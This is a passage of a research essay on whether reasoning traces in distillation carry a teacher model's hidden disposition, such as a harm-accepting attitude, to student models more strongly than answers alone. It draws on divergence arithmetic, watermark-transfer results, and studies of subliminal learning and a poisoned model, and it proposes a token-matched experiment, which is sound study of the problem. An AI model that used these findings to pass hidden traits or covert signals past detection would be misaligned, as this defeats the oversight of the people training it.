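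Here w₁, w₂, … are the tokens of the response, including the end marker. A(wₜ | …) is the probability that teacher A gives token wₜ after the question and all earlier tokens, and B(wₜ | …) is teacher B's probability for the same token in the same context. The sum runs over every position t, and E is the average over the responses that A might write. Each position's average contribution is zero or positive, and a position where the teachers' probabilities are the same contributes nothing.

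For example, suppose that after "the load is", A gives "spread" a probability of 0.6 and "distributed" 0.4, while B does the reverse. The position contributes 0.6 · log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.081 nats. An examiner who gains 0.69 nats (one bit) can double the odds on A.

Now divide the response into a trace r and a final answer y. The divergence divides too:

D(r, y) = D(y) + E[ D(r | y) ]

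D(r, y) is the divergence for the whole response. D(y) is the divergence for the answer alone, where the probability of an answer includes every trace that could have led to it. The last term measures how differently the two teachers reason on the way to the same answer. It can't be negative, so

D(r, y) ≥ D(y)

The trace and answer together therefore distinguish the teachers at least as well as the answer alone. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which implies that deleting part of a text cannot add information about its author. The comparison also holds for filtered data, as long as A and B describe the text left after filtering.

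### Identical letters, and 80 tokens against 4

Suppose both teachers answer 5,000 multiple-choice questions and the developer keeps only the questions that both got right. The two answer-only training sets then contain the same questions and answers, so D(y) is zero. Two students that start from the same model and train the same way on these sets will be the same, however different their teachers are and however many such questions are added. If students trained on the full responses differ, the difference must come from the traces.

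The result depends on the filter. If the developer filters each teacher's answers separately, different questions may remain for each teacher, and which ones remain reveals some information about that teacher. Training on the probabilities assigned to each answer would also distinguish the teachers, since one might give the correct letter a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.90.

A single-letter answer can carry a lot of information when the question tests the disposition directly. Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of scenarios, and their harm-avoiding teacher did so in 56.3%. If each choice were drawn independently at those rates, one letter would provide about 0.20 nats, as much as two and a half positions like the one after "the load is".

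The second example has answers written in prose. Divergence tokens made up about 2% of positions in Tang and Yen's solutions. At that rate, a 4,000-token trace contains about 80 of them and a 200-token answer about 4. If each contributes 0.081 nats, the trace provides 6.5 nats, which turns even odds into about 650 to 1. The answer provides 0.32 nats, which turns them into about 1.4 to 1. By the same arithmetic, 32 one-letter choices about harm would provide as many nats as the whole trace.

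These odds are for one response, but students train on thousands. Ten thousand such answers would contain about 40,000 divergence tokens. Tang and Yen's students picked up their teachers' attitudes from training sets with about 76,000 of these tokens, and 19,000 answers would contain as many. If a trait appears in full once the student has seen enough evidence, a large set of answers could provide it.

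There is some evidence that transfer can level off in this way. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) trained students to match a randomly chosen part of a biased teacher's internal state. Once students matched 500 dimensions, they showed the bias nearly as often as the teacher, and matching more added little. However, the experiment varied how many dimensions students matched, not the number of tokens.

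### How much of a trace depends on the teacher

Most of the information in a trace is about the problem. Schulman notes that language models usually have a loss of about one bit per token on their training data, so memorizing a 4,000-token trace takes up to about 4,000 bits. He adds that this overstates what a model needs to learn anything general. In the example above, the 6.5 nats that distinguish the teachers are about 9 of those 4,000 bits.

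At many positions, a teacher has only a few likely tokens to choose from. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes that a teacher's probabilities can be highly concentrated on a few tokens, and two teachers that are both nearly certain of the same token can't differ much there. The student may also have been likely to write much of the text before distillation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the probabilities that the teacher and the original student give to each sentence the distilled student writes. It finds some sentences that both models would have written anyway.

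The rate of 2% is an average over different kinds of text. In the harm-accepting teacher's solutions, divergence tokens made up 0.9% of symbols, 2.5% of function words such as "the" and "with", and 3.0% of content words. At these rates, a 4,000-token trace written entirely in symbols would contain about 38 divergence tokens, and a 200-token answer without symbols would contain 5 or 6. The ratio of trace to answer would fall from 20 to about 7. Real traces mix symbols and words, so this is an extreme case, but divergence tokens probably make up less than 2% of a mathematical derivation.

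Tang and Yen suggest that number lists have a higher density than worked solutions because they leave more positions open. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* found that random numbers and gibberish transferred a bias better than medical text did, so how unconstrained the text is may matter more than its length.

Tokens also depend on one another. The divergence formula accounts for this because each probability is conditioned on the earlier text, but a simple count does not. Lu gives an example in which a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher gives low scores to the phrases that lead to the wrong final answer but doesn't penalize the answer itself, because the text before it makes it entirely predictable.

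Deleting a trace removes this predictability. Suppose A usually solves equations by factoring and B by completing the square. In a full response, the trace shows the method early, so the written answer adds almost no evidence about whether A or B wrote it. In answer-only data, the same answer may be the first sign of the method. Counting the divergence tokens in the answer part of a full response can therefore underestimate what the answer reveals on its own, and 4 may be too low.

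### What watermarks show about length

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a company puts into its model's output by using a secret key to help choose each token. Anyone with the key can test for the pattern. Because the company knows exactly what signal it planted, watermarks are a good way to study how evidence grows as a text gets longer.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give the mathematics for the basic watermark that their own method builds on. The detector scores each of the T tokens in a text and adds up the scores. Without a watermark, the total averages T with a standard deviation of √T. With one, the average rises by at least 0.645 · H, where H is the total entropy. Entropy is high at a position where several next tokens are plausible and close to zero where the model is sure of one. If h is the average entropy per token, then H = hT and

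signal / noise ≥ 0.645 · hT / √T = 0.645 · h · √T

If entropy per token is equal, the signal from a 4,000-token text, measured in standard deviations, is therefore √20, or about 4.5, times as large as the signal from a 200-token text. This is consistent with the factor of 20 in the divergence example, because evidence in nats grows roughly with the square of the number of standard deviations. If tokens in the trace had half the entropy of those in the answer, the factor would fall from 4.5 to about 2.2.

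Those results concern the watermarked text itself. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues looked for the watermark in student models. They trained Llama-1-7B on 100,000 instructions and answers from a watermarked Llama-2 model, about 14 million tokens, then calculated the probability that an unmarked model would score as highly by chance. The table lists the base-10 logarithm of that probability, so −20 means one chance in 10²⁰.

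| Training | Power of ten |
|---|---|
| One pass over the data | −20.8 |
| Two passes | −29.2 |
| Three passes | −33.2 |
| Four passes | −34.8 |
| Standard learning rate, full fine-tuning | −32.4 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | −58.0 |
| Q-LoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA | −11.0 |

Each repetition of the data helped less than the one before, and the fourth pass added little. Raising the learning rate strengthened the mark far more, without any extra text. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) summarizes this work as showing that a mark is easier to detect the more closely a model fits the marked data.

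In the same experiments, when the researchers counted repeated sequences as new evidence, their test falsely flagged models that had never seen a watermark, putting the odds of such a result arising by chance at less than one in 10³⁰. Dropping the repeats removed the false alarm. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that a model may repeat a marked phrase only because it is copying the text in front of it. Similarly, repeated uses of "wait, let me check" in a trace should not be counted as independent clues to its author.

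A student can carry a very clear watermark and still perform about the same. The student trained entirely on watermarked text averaged 15.7% on a set of benchmarks, and the one trained on unmarked text averaged 15.8%. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that watermarked reasoning traces shifted the student's parameters slightly in a distinctive direction, separate from the change that came from learning mathematics.

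Chang and colleagues' detector used this direction to identify 79% of 1,200 students when the watermark at each position depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. A detector that counts marked tokens identified 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. The counting method also lost most of its power when the teacher nearly always chose its most probable token, so traces of the same length can leave a strong mark or a barely detectable one. A watermark, unlike a disposition, is meant to have no effect on behavior, so these studies show only that information can pass from teacher to student without behavior passing too.

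The contrast is sharper when the training method changes. Q-LoRA weakened the watermark, but Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree with Nief and colleagues that hidden traits pass more readily with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The models and data were different, but it seems the same change in training can make a teacher's mark harder to detect and its hidden traits more likely to appear. Feng and colleagues also found that more data strengthens the transfer of hidden traits. This fits the counting argument, but they explain it by proposing that extra data constrains the student much as LoRA does.

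### Length and the size of a training step

When the loss is averaged over each response, the 80 divergence tokens in a 4,000-token trace have 2% of the weight, the same as the 4 in a 200-token answer. So twenty times as many divergence tokens do not push the student twenty times as hard. The trace mainly provides a less noisy training signal, drawn from more varied contexts.

Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues in their formula, add up the token losses instead of averaging them, so a long trace produces a larger raw update. But Chen and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales its updates and so cancels most of any constant factor. When the average covers a whole batch of responses, a question with an 8,000-token trace gets eight times the weight of one with a 1,000-token trace, so the student learns most from the problems with long traces.

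Studies of skill transfer confirm that many tokens contribute very little to training. In *TIP*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) used teachers to score text that the students generated. At 40% to 47% of positions, the student's prediction was already confident and matched the teacher's, so there was almost nothing to learn. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 76.7% on MATH-500 after training on all tokens, 78.6% after training on half of them, chosen mostly where its predictions were uncertain, and 70.8% after training on a tenth. This doesn't by itself weaken the case for traces, because answers contain predictable tokens too, but it would if traces contained a larger share of them.

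More information per token doesn't guarantee more learning either. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), Yang, Lai and colleagues trained five students on traces from eleven teachers. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B had an average loss of 1.36 nats per token on traces from gpt-oss-20B, about twice its loss of 0.65 on traces from Qwen3-8B. But it scored 42.7% in mathematics after training on the gpt-oss-20B traces and 52.0% after training on the Qwen3-8B traces. More predictable traces weren't always better, since a set with a loss of 0.55 led to a score of 47.6%. These scores measure only mathematical skill, and the student may well have picked up more of gpt-oss-20B's style while learning less mathematics from it.

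In Lu's own experiment, distillation sped up learning by much less than a count of bits would suggest. He trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model, which caught up in fewer than 10 steps. By Schulman's estimate, learning from every token should provide roughly a thousand times as much information as learning from one reward, yet distillation needed only 7 to 10 times fewer steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the same puzzle of why reinforcement learning works surprisingly well when it learns so few bits.

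### From the student's traces to its choices

A student may also learn to reason differently in a way that has little effect on what it does. For example, Foerster and colleagues' poisoned model switched problems in most of its traces but few of its answers. Tang and Yen provide some evidence on dispositions from an experiment in which the teachers only scored the students' writing. They tested those students on the same scenarios with and without reasoning before the choice.

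| Student | Gap with reasoning (points) | Gap without reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 9.1 | 8.5 |

The gaps are averages over three runs. For Granite, nearly all of the gap remained when the model chose immediately, so the disposition wasn't confined to its traces. For Qwen2.5-7B, almost half of it disappeared, and in one run the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

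The theorem shows only that adding a trace can't make two teachers harder for an ideal examiner to tell apart. How much more of a disposition a real student acquires from traces has to be measured. The student can even acquire less, as in one experiment with inoculation prompting, where the student trained on traces gave slightly fewer misaligned replies than the student trained on answers.

### A token-matched experiment

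To find out whether traces have a special effect or just contain more text, researchers could compare a few traces with many answers. They would start with two versions of one reasoning model that have opposite attitudes to harm, as Tang and Yen did, and keep only questions that both answer correctly. Both teachers would reason before every answer, and the researchers would then delete the traces from any training set that shouldn't include them. The final answers would need to be prose, because the two teachers' correct answers would be identical if they were only letters. The table shows four training sets to make from each teacher, using the lengths from the earlier example.

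| Training set | Questions | Responses per question | Tokens per response | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces and answers | 1,000 | 1 | 4,200 | 4.2 million |
| Answers to many questions | 21,000 | 1 | 200 | 4.2 million |
| Many answers to the same questions | 1,000 | 21 | 200 | 4.2 million |
| One answer to each question | 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 0.2 million |

For each set, the researchers would measure the gap in harm avoidance between the students of the two teachers. Comparing the set with traces and answers to the set with one answer per question would show the extra transfer in ordinary use, where deleting the traces also removes most of the text. The two sets with many answers replace the missing tokens. If their gaps were as large as the gap from traces, the amount of text would be enough to explain the extra transfer. If traces still produced a larger gap, they would pass on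 more of the disposition per token.

The third set is included because 21,000 questions cover more subjects than 1,000, which might help a trait spread. Its weakness is that 21 answers to one question will repeat each other. Batches in the three large sets should contain the same number of tokens, so the students also take the same number of training steps. Chen and colleagues used a similar control for skill when they gave students either the first or the second half of each response.

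The researchers should also calculate the probability that each teacher gives to every token in the training sets. They could then measure how many nats separate the teachers in each set without assuming that 2% of tokens matter or that each of those tokens contributes equally. If two sets with equal divergence produced different gaps, something other than the amount of information would have to explain the difference.

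Testing every student with reasoning on and off would show whether the answer-trained students had stopped reasoning. With three runs for each teacher and training set, the experiment needs 24 students. Tang and Yen trained each of theirs on about 3.8 million tokens in under two hours on a single GPU, so the experiment would need only modest computing, although long traces take somewhat more. Three runs might be too few to detect a small effect, since Tang and Yen's gaps varied by several points between runs. Feng and colleagues' findings also make it worth repeating the comparison with full fine-tuning, where a hidden disposition might not pass through either kind of text.
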